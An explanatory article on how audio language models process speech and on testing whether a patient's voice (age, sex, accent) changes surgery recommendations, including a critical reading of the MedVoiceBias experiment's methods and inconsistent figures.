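# Voice-based bias in audio language models that give medical recommendations

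## How a spoken question reaches a language model

An audio language model is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Research papers also call it an audio LLM, a SpeechLLM or a LALM. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) places it in a wider family that also includes models of speech alone. Because the input is a recording, a patient's accent, pitch and manner of speaking reach the model along with the words. Researchers have begun to test whether those features change the medical advice when the clinical content stays the same.

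Suppose two patients describe the same abdominal pain in the same words: it started near the navel, moved to the lower right side overnight and gets worse with coughing. The transcripts would be identical, but one voice is high and quick, while the other is low, slow and a little rough. A model receives one recording at a time and must say whether the patient needs surgery. Tam and Chen (2025) tested cases like this in *MedVoiceBias*. They used software to read 170 patient descriptions from DDXPlus, a dataset for testing diagnosis, in 36 voices, and asked six models for a decision on surgery.

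### From sound wave to answer

Every recording starts as a waveform, a list of numbers that track the air pressure at the microphone. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni uses 16,000 of these numbers per second, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). The young voices in Tam and Chen's experiment took an average of 34 seconds per case, which comes to 544,000 numbers. The waveform keeps nearly everything a person could hear in the voice, as well as background noise in the room.

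Software then turns the waveform into a mel spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. It slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step. The 34-second recording becomes about 3,400 columns of 128 numbers each. Vowels, pauses and breathiness all affect these numbers.

Next, the audio encoder, a neural network, combines every sixteen columns into one and relates the results to one another, so that each output reflects the surrounding audio as well as its own moment. It produces one vector (a list of numbers) for every 160 milliseconds, which is somewhat less than a syllable of ordinary speech. The whole case becomes about 212 vectors. A slower voice produces more vectors for the same text. The older voices in Tam and Chen's set took 42.4 seconds on average, or 265 vectors.

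If a model loses information about the speaker's voice, it probably does so in the encoder. The Qwen Team trained its encoder on 40 million hours of audio paired with text, a task that rewards whatever helps to recover the words. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) suggests that a similar encoder, in Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, may compress away speaker traits, timbre and prosody. An encoder is unlikely to separate the voice completely from the words, though. An editor can delete the word "she" from a text, but Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that speech can't be edited this way, because the words, the accent and the speaker's identity overlap in time and frequency.

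*Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two formats for the encoder's output. Continuous embeddings are vectors like the ones above, and they keep fine acoustic detail. To produce discrete tokens, the system replaces each stretch of sound with an entry from a fixed list, which loses some of that detail but gives a format that resembles text.

A connector, often a small network of a few layers, converts the encoder's vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model, called the backbone, usually started as a text-only model. Wang and colleagues note that developers often freeze it or adjust it only lightly when they add sound. The backbone receives 212 vectors and a written instruction to decide on surgery. It processes the whole sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next word, including "yes" and "no".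 The two patients' vectors differ, and the design does not guarantee that the two sets of probabilities will match, but experiments are needed to show whether models use what they receive about a speaker. In Qwen3.5-Omni, a component called the Thinker writes the answer as text, and another, the Talker, speaks it.

Some recent models have no encoder. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. et al., 2026) examines Google's Gemma-4-12B, which cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and maps each one into the language model in a single linear step. The 34-second recording gives 850 pieces. The software evens out the volume beforehand, but there is no earlier network that could reduce the information about the speaker's voice. The language model's own 48 layers do the remaining processing.

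### The cascade

In the traditional design, called a cascade, a speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the question, and a text-only language model receives the transcript but no audio. If the recogniser makes no mistakes, the two patients with abdominal pain produce the same transcript. Any difference between the two answers would come from randomness in how the model generates text.

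Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, puts the loss in mathematical terms. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer to a task. The "acoustic surplus" of the task is

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The transcript comes from the audio and cannot reveal more than the audio does, so the surplus never falls below zero. It is close to zero when the task is to answer a factual question or sort news stories by topic. It is larger for emotion or sarcasm, since the same words can carry opposite meanings.

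If the symptoms a patient describes are enough to answer the surgery question, the patient's voice adds no useful information to the transcript. But if strain in the voice from pain bears on the diagnosis, the transcript leaves out evidence that a doctor in the room would have. An audio language model may respond to the voice even when it adds nothing useful.

A cascade still passes on some information about the voice. The recogniser may write down hesitations and dialect words, and it may get words wrong. In one of Billa's examples, "mountie" was transcribed as "Amante", which removed the clue that pointed to Canada. If a recogniser makes more errors with one of the two patients than with the other, the text model receives different words because of their voices.

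The standard measure of such mistakes is word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. Suppose a patient says the ten-word sentence "I have no fever but the pain is getting worse", and the transcript reads "I have fever but the the pain is getting worst". The recogniser has dropped "no", repeated "the" and replaced "worse" with "worst", so the word error rate is three in ten, or 30%. Only the missing "no" would matter to a doctor, but word error rate counts all three errors equally.

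Insertions can also push the rate above 100%. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, LFM2-Audio, to transcribe spoken questions and measured a rate of 116.2% on one group of recordings. The model sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it, so a high rate can mean that a model failed to follow the instruction rather than misheard.

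### What a voice can suggest

A paralinguistic cue is anything in speech other than the words. Pitch, which is how high or low a voice sounds, is the easiest to measure. It follows the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans* (Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings of 12,901 Icelanders. When reading aloud, women in their twenties averaged about 223 hertz (vibrations per second) and women of 60 about 197. The average for men stayed at 124 hertz until around 60, then rose to 136.5 by the age of 90. The difference between women and men is far larger than any change with age, so pitch is a strong clue to a speaker's sex but a weak one to their age.

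Listeners can also use the rest of the voice, and they rarely mistake a speaker's sex. In an experiment reported in *Comparing accuracy in voice-based assessments of biological speaker traits across speech types* (Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard et al., 2023), they were right 95% of the time from a single vowel and 99% from a paragraph. They were much worse at judging body size, with a speaker's real height explaining at most 12% of the variation in their guesses.

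Health can also shift pitch. *Characterizing stroke-affected speech* compared speakers aged 40 to 50 and found that women who had had a stroke spoke at a lower pitch than healthy women. Among men, the difference was marginal and in the opposite direction. A low pitch in a woman's voice may reflect age, illness, or how she has always sounded.

Prosody is the pattern of pitch, timing and stress across an utterance, including the rise at the end of a question and the pace of a whole sentence. Pace has a considerable effect on how old a speaker sounds. For *Vocal Age Disguise*, Skoog Waller and Eriksson (2016) recorded 36 Swedish speakers, sometimes in their natural voice and sometimes trying to sound older or younger, and asked 60 students to guess their ages. In their natural voices, women in their early twenties spoke 4.21 syllables a second and women in their early sixties 3.54. The difference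 was slightly smaller for men. Each extra syllable per second lowered the students' guesses by about seven and a half years, while pitch made no reliable difference. The whole statistical model explained only about a quarter of the variation, so the students must have used other cues too. An earlier experiment, *Can you hear my age?*, found that pace had the strongest effect for old speakers.

Pain can change prosody. A review by Tobey-Moore, Iyer and colleagues (2026), *Leveraging voice biomarkers to quantify chronic pain*, links pitch, loudness and small irregularities in the voice to how much pain a person is in. The evidence is thin. One of the studies it reviewed applied heat to 50 students, and another recorded 30 adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Still, the findings suggest that the low, slow voice in the surgery case might belong to an older patient or to one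 in more pain.

Voice quality is the texture of a voice, such as clear, breathy, creaky or hoarse. It depends on how evenly the vocal folds vibrate and how well they close. Clinicians measure it with jitter, the tiny variation in timing from one vibration to the next; shimmer, the corresponding variation in loudness; and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the tone in a voice with the hiss. *Listening to the Mind* associates raised jitter and shimmer with conditions that affect motor coordination. *Early Detection of Glottic Cancer Through Machine Learning and Acoustic Voice Analysis* describes how a tumour on the vocal folds disturbs their vibration early on. But many healthy people have creaky voices. *Using Crowd-Sourced Speech Data to Study Socially Constrained Variation in Nonmodal Phonation* reports that creak tends to go with low pitch, and that measures of voice quality vary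 somewhat with gender, age and education.

Accent is a way of pronouncing a language that goes with a region, a first language or a social group. Much of an accent is in the vowels, which differ in their formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that separate "meet" from "met". An accent can suggest where someone grew up, but it need not match their nationality. *VoxAnon* (2026), a collection of voices for privacy research, leaves out speakers whose accent, as predicted by software, did not match their recorded nationality.

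Accent is also hard to separate from the rest of a voice. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) reports an experiment in which listeners rated synthetic copies of Australian and Scottish speakers' voices, once for accent and once for resemblance to the speaker. Although listeners were told to keep the two judgements separate, the synthesis systems ranked in the same order on both ratings for three of the four speakers.

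### Perceived and self-reported demographics

Perceived demographics are the age, gender or origin that a listener or model would infer from a voice, whether or not the inference is right. Self-reported demographics are what speakers say about themselves. The two differ often enough to matter. Tam and Chen took their speakers from Common Voice, a public collection in which volunteers state their own age and gender. They checked 200 random profiles and found that 23% of them did not sound like the stated demographics, mostly because of age. In Skoog Waller and Eriksson's study, listeners estimated that speakers in their early sixties were 53 on average.

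Researchers sometimes use software to assign the labels, which adds another source of error. *VoxAnon* used a tool that had correctly identified gender for 94.5% of a test group and age for 74%, then checked the tool's output against other records. According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), listeners also assign a race, a gender and a region, even to a synthetic voice, whether or not the person behind the voice would recognise the description.

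The right label depends on the question. An experiment on how a model responds to sound needs labels for how speakers are perceived, since the model receives only the sound. Finding out which patients would bear the consequences requires labels for their actual characteristics. Tam and Chen kept 12 speakers whose age and gender three annotators agreed on. This allows a clean comparison between young and old voices, but it leaves out people who sound much younger or older than they are, and a real clinic would see many of them.

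### The same words in different voices

Two real patients never say a sentence in exactly the same way, and they rarely use the same microphone. Experimenters avoid these differences by using speech synthesis, which turns text into speech. One form of it, voice cloning, produces new speech in a recorded speaker's voice. It is now a common product feature, and Qwen3.5-Omni, for example, can answer in a voice copied from a sample the user supplies.

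Tam and Chen cloned their 12 speakers with a synthesis model called Sesame-1B. They added four more young speakers, each recorded in six styles such as sad, laughing and whispering, which makes 36 voices. Long passages reduced the sound quality, so they generated the speech one sentence at a time, with three takes of each. They transcribed the takes with Whisper and kept the take with the lowest word error rate for each sentence. The average error rate was 6.4%. Picking the clearest take helps keep the words the same across voices, but it probably also removes some of the hard-to-recognise speech that real patients would produce.

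In a study outside medicine, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used a different cloning system, MegaTTS3, to speak 40 questions in six English accents, with one male-sounding and one female-sounding voice for each accent. They also made a version of each recording with hesitations, which brought the total to 960. But each combination of accent and gender was represented by only one speaker. If a model answered the Indian English woman differently, the cause might be her accent, her gender, something peculiar to her voice, or a flaw in the cloned copy. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate these causes.

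*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* cites work in which people could tell clones of their own voice from real recordings with high accuracy. The clones differed mainly in accent and prosody, two of the features that a test of voice bias needs to reproduce.

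## What counts as voice bias in medical advice

With cloned voices, an experimenter can give a model the same patient description in two voices, with the same instruction, and compare the recommendations. The clinical words are identical, so wording can't explain a difference. But a difference alone doesn't show voice bias, because several things besides the speaker's voice can produce one.

### Five sources of difference

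A speaker effect is a difference in a model's output when two voices say the same words. If a model reliably recommends surgery when a patient describes abdominal pain in a high, quick voice, but not when a patient gives the same description in a low, slow one, something in the sound has changed the recommendation.

A modality shift is a difference in output between written and spoken input with the same words. Some models might recommend surgery less often for spoken cases than for typed ones, by the same amount for every speaker. An experimenter who compares the text with only one voice can't tell whether the model is responding to speech in general or to that particular voice.

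A cascade leaves a transcript that anyone can check for errors, while an audio language model may mishear without leaving a record. If it misses the "no" in "no fever" more often in one voice, the harm to the patient is the same as from any other speaker effect, but the remedy is better recognition. Mishearing can also produce a useless answer. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) separates "interaction failure", where the reply is off-topic or incoherent, from bias in the content of coherent replies. A yes-or-no test can blur this distinction if the experimenter counts everything except "yes" as "no", because a confused reply is then recorded as advice against surgery.

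Two recordings of the same words can differ in a clinical sign, such as slurred speech or laboured breathing, and a different recommendation may then be correct.

The noise floor is the difference in output when nothing relevant has changed. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same recording can get a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next. Experimenters can largely remove this randomness by making the model always choose the most probable word, as Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) did in *VIBE*, a non-medical test of stereotyping. Synthetic speech adds more variation because the same cloned voice reads a sentence slightly differently each time, and rerunning the model on one recording doesn't measure this.

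Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, cover both kinds of noise in another non-medical test. Their software spoke 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten styles, and they made 1,200 repeat renderings to estimate the noise. They then calculated

effect of voice = D(original, different voice) − D(original, same voice rendered again)

where D is the average distance between a model's two responses, based on both their wording and their sound. They did the same for a change of sentence and divided one result by the other. The ratio was 0.23 for OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and 0.19 for Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. In other words, changing the voice moved the response about a fifth as far as changing what the person said.

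### A worked example

Suppose a model decides whether to recommend surgery in 100 invented cases. It recommends surgery in 40 cases when given the text, in 30 when given recordings in voice A, and in 30 when given recordings in voice B. When the experimenter runs the voice A recordings again, the model recommends surgery in 28 cases. When it is given a speech recogniser's transcripts of the voice A recordings, it recommends surgery in 36. Comparing the decisions case by case gives the following counts.

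| Comparison | Yes became no | No became yes | Decisions changed | Change in rate (percentage points) | Changes above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice A, run again (noise floor) | 4 | 2 | 6 | −2 | – |
| Voice A to voice B (speaker effect) | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Text to voice A (modality shift) | 16 | 6 | 22 | −10 | 16 |
| Text to transcript of voice A (transcription error) | 7 | 3 | 10 | −4 | 4 |

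The model recommended surgery 30 times for each voice, but its advice for 18 of the 100 patients changed with the voice. Comparing only the rates would miss these changes because equal numbers went in each direction. Six decisions also changed when the experimenter ran voice A again, which leaves about 12 changes that run-to-run variation does not explain.

The subtraction is approximate, because a random change and a change due to the voice can cancel out in the same case. It also assumes that the model's answers vary randomly as much with text as with speech, which a careful experimenter would check by running the text twice. The last row measures the recogniser's mistakes, which may not be the ones the audio language model makes. The experimenter would also need transcripts of voice B to find out whether mishearing explains part of the speaker effect. Clinical signs have no row because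 counting decisions can't reveal them, and a clinician has to listen to the recordings to find them.

Reversals in both directions also occur when people make the decisions. Leech, Irby‐Shasanmi and Mitchell (2018), in *Are you accepting new patients?*, had pairs of women phone 205 American doctors' offices about a check-up for a child. In each pair, one caller had a name or an accent that suggested she was Black, and the other was a control. The offices gave an unqualified yes to 71% of the first group and 76% of the controls, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with matching answers and tests whether the rest lean one way. The odds ratio was 0.55, so for every 100 offices that said yes only to the control caller, about 55 said yes only to the caller with the Black name or accent. No office received two control calls,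 so the study can't show how many of these reversals were noise.

McNemar's test detects whether a model's advice leans towards one voice. In the invented example, nine reversals in one direction balance nine in the other, so the test would find no lean. It therefore misses the unreliability of a model whose advice changes with the voice but in no consistent direction.

### From a difference to an unfair difference

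The argument that a speaker effect is unfair has four premises:

1. The two recordings contain the same clinical words.
2. Nothing else in the recordings bears on which recommendation is right.
3. Patients who do not differ in anything that bears on the right recommendation should receive the same one.
4. The model's recommendations differ between the voices by more than the noise floor.

If all four premises hold, the model is giving some patients different advice for a reason unrelated to their care. An experimenter can check premises 1 and 4. Premise 3 is the old principle of treating like cases alike, and the main objection to it concerns borderline cases. If a good surgeon could reasonably operate or wait, perhaps neither the patient who has surgery nor the one who waits has a complaint. That may be true for a single patient, but it is much less convincing when borderline decisions keep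 going against people with the same kind of voice.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. Lin and colleagues therefore limit their definition of bias in *VIBE* to tasks where the speaker's demographics are irrelevant, such as writing a story about an imaginary person. In those tasks, they expect a fair model to give every group the same spread of answers. In medicine, however, age and sex are often relevant.

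A model can show no speaker effect and still give bad advice. One that advised everyone against surgery, for example, would give the wrong advice to every patient who needed an operation. Lin and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they asked models to assess job candidates. Bias scores were low partly because most models rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and suggested average pay.

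Premise 2 clearly held in an experiment with human dispatchers. *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance* (Boidron, Boudenia and colleagues, 2016) simulated a French emergency call centre. Thirty-four physicians and 50 operators without medical training each took a call from a father whose two-year-old had just had a convulsion with a fever. An actor had recorded 78 short replies, and an experimenter chose the one that fitted each question. Software lowered the actor's pitch by one semitone (the step between neighbouring piano keys) for some participants and raised it by one semitone for the others, shifting the resonances of his voice to match.

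The physicians sent a high-priority vehicle in 88% of calls with the deeper voice and 41% of calls with the higher one. The operators did so in 29% and 25% of calls, respectively. Three physicians had reviewed the case beforehand and agreed that it did not need an emergency ambulance. The caller was also the child's father, so his voice could not contain a sign of the child's illness. The deeper voice made him seem physically stronger, but not older or of a higher social class. This is good evidence that a voice alone can sway medical decisions, though it comes from one actor, one story and a fairly small group of physicians. Each participant took only one call, so the experiment cannot show case-level reversals.

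There is less evidence about patients' accents. *Accent bias and equity*, a 2025 review by Roth, found that research on accents in healthcare has mostly examined how people judge doctors and therapists.

### Age as a stand-in for frailty

Premise 2 is harder to defend when the voice sounds old. Suppose a model recommends surgery less often for older voices, and someone defends this by saying that surgery is riskier for older people. The model may be using age as a demographic proxy, a group trait that stands in for a clinical fact it loosely tracks. Here that fact is frailty, a reduced ability to recover from a shock such as an operation. *Age is the wrong axis*, an article on lung cancer surgery, says that a robust 82-year-old may have more reserve than an unfit 70-year-old.

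Age can be a poor guide to frailty. Girnyi, Boccardi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Chronological Age Adequately Stratify Perioperative Risk?*, followed 223 adults who had planned abdominal surgery. They classed patients as frail if they had at least three of five signs: unintended weight loss, exhaustion, low activity, slowness and a weak grip. Of the patients aged 70 or over, 58% were not frail, so a surgeon who assumed frailty from age would have been wrong about most of them. Of the younger patients, 7.7% were frail. Four of the ten frail younger patients stayed in hospital for more than ten days, compared with two of the 19 fit older ones. Those groups are tiny, but in the whole sample frailty still predicted a long stay after the researchers adjusted for other factors, and age did not.

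A much larger study points the other way. In *Age, Frailty, and Comorbidity as Predictors of Mortality and Failure to Rescue*, Wells, Varghese and colleagues (2026) used the records of 21,729 New Zealanders aged 65 or over who had surgery for cancers of the digestive system. Within 90 days, 3.4% of those aged 65 to 69 and 11.9% of those aged 85 or over had died. After adjustment for frailty and other illnesses, each additional five years of age still raised the odds of death by 40%. The frailty score came from diagnosis codes in hospital records, which may miss frailty in people who had rarely been admitted, so some of the apparent effect of age could be unrecorded frailty. Still, the study measured deaths across a whole country, and its results strongly suggest that age helps predict surgical risk even when frailty is known.

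So the defence is partly right about age. It is much weaker for a voice, which gives only a perceived age that can be wrong by years. If the patient states their age, the sound of their voice adds no information about it, so age can't justify a remaining difference between the old-sounding and young-sounding versions. If the patient doesn't state it, the model can ask. Experimenters can therefore make the test more informative by including the patient's age in the case, and ideally how far they can walk and whether they have lost weight.

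### Sex and slurred speech

A female-sounding voice is a harder case, because listeners are nearly always right about a speaker's sex, and sex can change the likely diagnosis. Tam and Chen mention gallbladder inflammation as a legitimate reason why women have more surgery than men. In women, pain in the lower right abdomen can also come from the ovaries or from pregnancy. A model that considers these causes when it receives a female voice may be reasoning well.

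That justification has limits that an experimenter can test. It applies only to cases in which sex changes the diagnosis, so it gives no reason to treat a broken wrist differently. Clinicians can mark the relevant cases in advance. The difference in advice should also disappear once the patient states their sex. Even guesses that are usually right will sometimes be wrong, for instance about a woman with a deep voice or a transgender patient whose anatomy the voice does not reveal.

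Premise 2 is false for slurred speech, which is a well-known warning sign of stroke. If one caller says clearly that they feel a bit strange, and another slurs the same words, the second may need an ambulance. The fixed-words test would record a speaker effect in a model that treated the two callers differently, but a model that treated them the same would be dangerous. The slurring is evidence about this patient's body, whereas an old-sounding voice suggests that the patient belongs to a group in which frailty is more common. But some people have slurred their words all their lives, for example because of cerebral palsy. The sign of a stroke is a change from the person's usual speech, which a single recording can't show.

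### Counting speakers instead of recordings

The speaker has to be the unit of analysis in a test for voice bias, because age, gender and accent belong to the speaker. One of the collections used in *VIBE* has 9,600 recordings, made by 24 speakers with non-native accents who each read the same 400 sentences. If a model responds oddly to one man's nasal tone, it may do so in all 400 of his recordings, and a test that treats those responses as independent will mistake the effect of his voice for a pattern in his group.

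Lin and colleagues handle this with a speaker-level permutation test. Suppose four young and four old speakers each read the 100 invented cases. The model recommends surgery 52, 44, 30 and 26 times for the young speakers, and 36, 32, 28 and 20 times for the old ones. The averages are 38 and 29, a gap of nine percentage points. A conventional test on all 800 answers gives a p-value of about 0.007, meaning a gap this large would be very rare if age made no difference and every answer were independent.

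If age makes no difference, the labels "young" and "old" are arbitrary. The permutation test therefore reassigns them among the speakers, keeping each speaker's 100 answers together, and recalculates the gap. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight speakers young and four old, and 20 of these produce a gap of at least nine points in either direction, so the p-value is 20/70, or 0.29. The gap could easily come from the two young speakers who happened to get high rates.

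With more speakers there are too many combinations to list, so a computer tries a random selection, typically 10,000. Shamsaie and Modarressi calculate

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (10,000 + 1)

where the added ones count the real arrangement. When they simulated data with no true difference between groups, the test raised a false alarm 5.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

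The same arithmetic shows why one voice per group is not enough. With one young and one old speaker, swapping the labels gives a gap of the same size, so the p-value is always 1, however many cases they read. The lowest possible p-value is 0.33 with two speakers in each group and 0.10 with three. A p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold requires at least four speakers in each group.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, which limits what they could learn about differences between groups. One model's answers stayed closer to the topic of the question for the Eastern European woman than for the Eastern European man, with average similarity scores of 0.77 and 0.65, but this difference may come from the two individual voices rather than from gender.

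Studies of human decisions have the same problem. Kugelmass (2016), in *Sorry, I'm Not Accepting New Patients*, left voicemails for 320 psychotherapists in New York and found that, among middle-class callers, Black callers were less likely than white callers to get an appointment. One actor voiced all the Black men and another all the white men, and the women's parts were divided the same way, so each racial comparison within a gender also compares two people. The same actors voiced the working-class callers, for whom there was no racial gap. This is some evidence that the middle-class gap wasn't caused by one actor's odd voice, but working-class callers got so few offers that a gap would have been hard to see. For the comparison between classes, Kugelmass kept the actor but changed the wording, so it can't test the effect of voice with the words held fixed.

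Sociolinguists have a partial solution, the matched guise, which Roth describes. One person speaks in both accents, and listeners believe they are hearing two people. This holds the speaker constant, but it requires someone who can do both accents convincingly. The alternative is to record several speakers for each accent. With synthetic speech, using several voices does not fully solve the problem, because the software may render an accent badly in every voice that has it. Shamsaie and Modarressi used a single synthesis system for all 24 of their voices and acknowledge that the way it produces accents could explain some of the differences they found. More voices from the same system would not show whether it does, but a second system or recordings of real speakers could.

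## The experiment on surgery recommendations

Tam and Chen's *MedVoiceBias*, posted in November 2025, is the main controlled experiment on whether a patient's voice changes a treatment recommendation. It uses six young and six old speakers, which is enough for a proper comparison of age groups. However, the largest differences it reports are between speech and text rather than between voices, and some of its results contradict each other.

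Tam and Chen chose surgery because recommending it is a high-stakes yes-or-no decision that often leaves room for judgement. There was also a precedent in a study by Omar and colleagues, which collected 432,000 answers about emergency cases from nine language models. Those models recommended invasive procedures more often for patients from marginalised groups.

### How the experiment worked

DDXPlus, the source of the 170 cases, covers 49 conditions. The 12 Common Voice volunteers were six men and six women. The young volunteers gave their age as 20 to 29 and the old ones as 60 or over. The four extra young speakers, two men and two women, come from Expresso, a collection of expressive speech. Their six speaking styles were happy, laughing, sad, confused, enunciated and whispered.

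A program that estimates speech quality scored the finished recordings 3.6 out of 5 for quality and 0.97 for intelligibility. Three people had agreed on the age and gender of the 12 original volunteers, but Tam and Chen describe no such check on the cloned voices, which may sound older or younger than the volunteers.

They tested GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash from Google, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni (with 3 and 7 billion parameters), and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which has 8 billion. Each model received every case in four forms:

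- the original text
- the text with a written description of the speaker added ("text plus profile")
- a transcript of the recording by Whisper
- the recording itself

Tam and Chen used two instructions for each form. With direct answering, the model had to decide on surgery immediately. With a version of chain-of-thought prompting, it had to name the likely disease before deciding. The model could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", and they counted only "yes" as a recommendation for surgery.

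### From text to audio

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model recommended surgery under direct answering. The last column is in percentage points.

| Model | Text | Transcript | Audio | Change from text to audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5 | 19.4 | 5.3 | −21.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 21.2 | 31.8 | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 97.6 | 14.8 | 75.3 | −22.3 |
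| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 11.2 | 5.3 | 20.6 | +9.4 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 53.9 | 26.5 | 88.8 | +34.9 |

GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery for 45 of the 170 patients (26%) when it received text and for nine when it received speech. Tam and Chen take this 80% relative reduction as a sign of "strong susceptibility to paralinguistic cues". But if the model were responding to cues in the voice, its recommendations should differ between voices, and they barely do. It recommended surgery for 3.6% of both young and old voices, 3.9% of male voices and 2.6% of female voices, all far below the rate for text.

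That change and the others in the last column are modality shifts. GPT-4o-mini may have changed some of its recommendations to "maybe", which the published rates combine with "no". It may also be more cautious in general when it receives speech. Neither explanation involves the patient's age, sex or mood.

The shift is real. Tam and Chen tested it with Fisher's exact test, which is meant for two separate groups of cases, but they used the same 170 cases in writing and in speech. McNemar's test would suit this design better, and for GPT-4o-mini it would lead to the same conclusion. Even if all nine cases with a spoken "yes" had a "no" in writing, 45 decisions would have changed from "yes" to "no" and only nine from "no" to "yes". Chance would almost never produce a split this uneven.

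Asking the models for a diagnosis first made most of the shifts much smaller. The average size of the change from text to audio fell from 15.4 percentage points to 4.3, and DeSTA2.5's fell from 34.9 to 1.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash's shift was larger than with direct answers. Its surgery recommendation rate under this instruction was 6.7% for text and 18.2% for audio.

It is hard to tell whether the written or the spoken cases got the better advice. DDXPlus gives diagnoses, but Tam and Chen do not explain how they decided which patients should have surgery. They report each model's accuracy on the text, but those scores can't be for the direct answers in the table. Gemini 2.0 Flash never recommended surgery, so its accuracy of 68.3% would mean that 68.3% of the patients did not need it. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery for 97.6% of the patients, so it could then have been right at most 34.1% of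 the time, but its reported accuracy is 63.9%. The scores may come from answers to the diagnosis-first instruction.

### The transcript and the written profile

The transcript condition should show why a model answers speech differently from text. If the cause is garbled words, a garbled transcript should change the answers in a similar way, but if the cause is the sound itself, the answers to the transcript should stay close to the answers to the text.

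Under direct answering, only GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery for transcripts at a rate between its rates for text and audio. Four of the other models recommended surgery less often for transcripts than for either, and Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended it more often. Tam and Chen describe the transcript results as intermediate and give Qwen2.5-Omni-3B as an example, although it recommended surgery for 97.6% of texts, 75.3% of recordings and 14.8% of transcripts.

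Tam and Chen attribute part of the difference to transcription errors. But the average word error rate was only 6.4%, which seems too low to explain why the model's answers changed from nearly always "yes" to usually "no". Something else probably differed between the conditions. Their released code processes text and transcripts with separate scripts, so the prompt or the layout of the case may have changed too. A cleaner test would insert the transcription errors into the original text and change nothing else.

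The text-plus-profile condition should show whether a model recommends surgery less often when it is told that the patient is old, rather than having to infer age from the voice. Strangely, the published rates for this condition match the text-only rates to the first decimal place for all six models under both instructions.

If the reported figures are right, the description made no difference to any of the 12 rates. That is hard to believe, because written labels strongly affected two of the same models in another experiment. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence and asked them to choose between a continuation that fit a stereotype and one that went against it. When the sentence came as text, adding a label saying the speaker was elderly raised the share of stereotypical choices from 39.3% to 65.7% for DeSTA2.5 and from 48.5%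 to 68.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni. This was not a medical test, and a model could use a label when it completes a sentence but ignore it when it decides whether to recommend surgery. Still, the 12 exact matches seem more likely to come from a table column copied by mistake or a description that never reached the models.

### Young and old voices

The comparison between age groups tests for a speaker effect because the cases are the same and only the voices differ. The rates below are percentages, and a negative gap means old voices received fewer recommendations.

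| Model | Direct: young | Direct: old | Gap | Diagnosis first: young | Diagnosis first: old | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 5.4 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 6.0 | 3.7 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3 | 17.9 | −7.4 | 16.1 | 8.5 | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 85.3 | 73.5 | −11.8 | 23.7 | 28.2 | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 16.8 | 14.9 | −1.9 | 25.8 | 22.6 | −3.2 |
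| DeSTA2.5 | 87.6 | 90.1 | +2.5 | 22.6 | 20.9 | −1.7 |

Tam and Chen emphasise the 11.8-point gap for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, about 20 patients in 170, and warn that it could lead to under-treatment of older people. But when the same model had to give a diagnosis first, it recommended more surgery for old voices than for young ones, which would not happen if it held a stable belief that old patients should avoid surgery.

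Gemini 2.5 Flash gives better evidence of an age effect, because its gap between old and young voices was nearly the same size and in the same direction under both instructions. When told to give a diagnosis first, it recommended surgery about half as often for old voices as for young ones. Under that instruction, all the other models except Qwen2.5-Omni-3B also recommended surgery less often for old voices, though most of their gaps were small.

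Tam and Chen expected a diagnosis to focus the models on the disease and remove the age gaps. They report that the average gap fell from 4.9 percentage points to 3.7, but the average for direct answers in their table is about 4.0, so the instruction made almost no difference. They also write that four models varied significantly with age under direct answering, but only three of the gaps reach the two-point minimum they set for highlighting a result.

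The age figures don't fit the overall audio figures either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall audio rate is 31.8%, which is higher than its rates for both young and old voices. An average of the two groups can't be higher than both. The figures for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B have the same problem.

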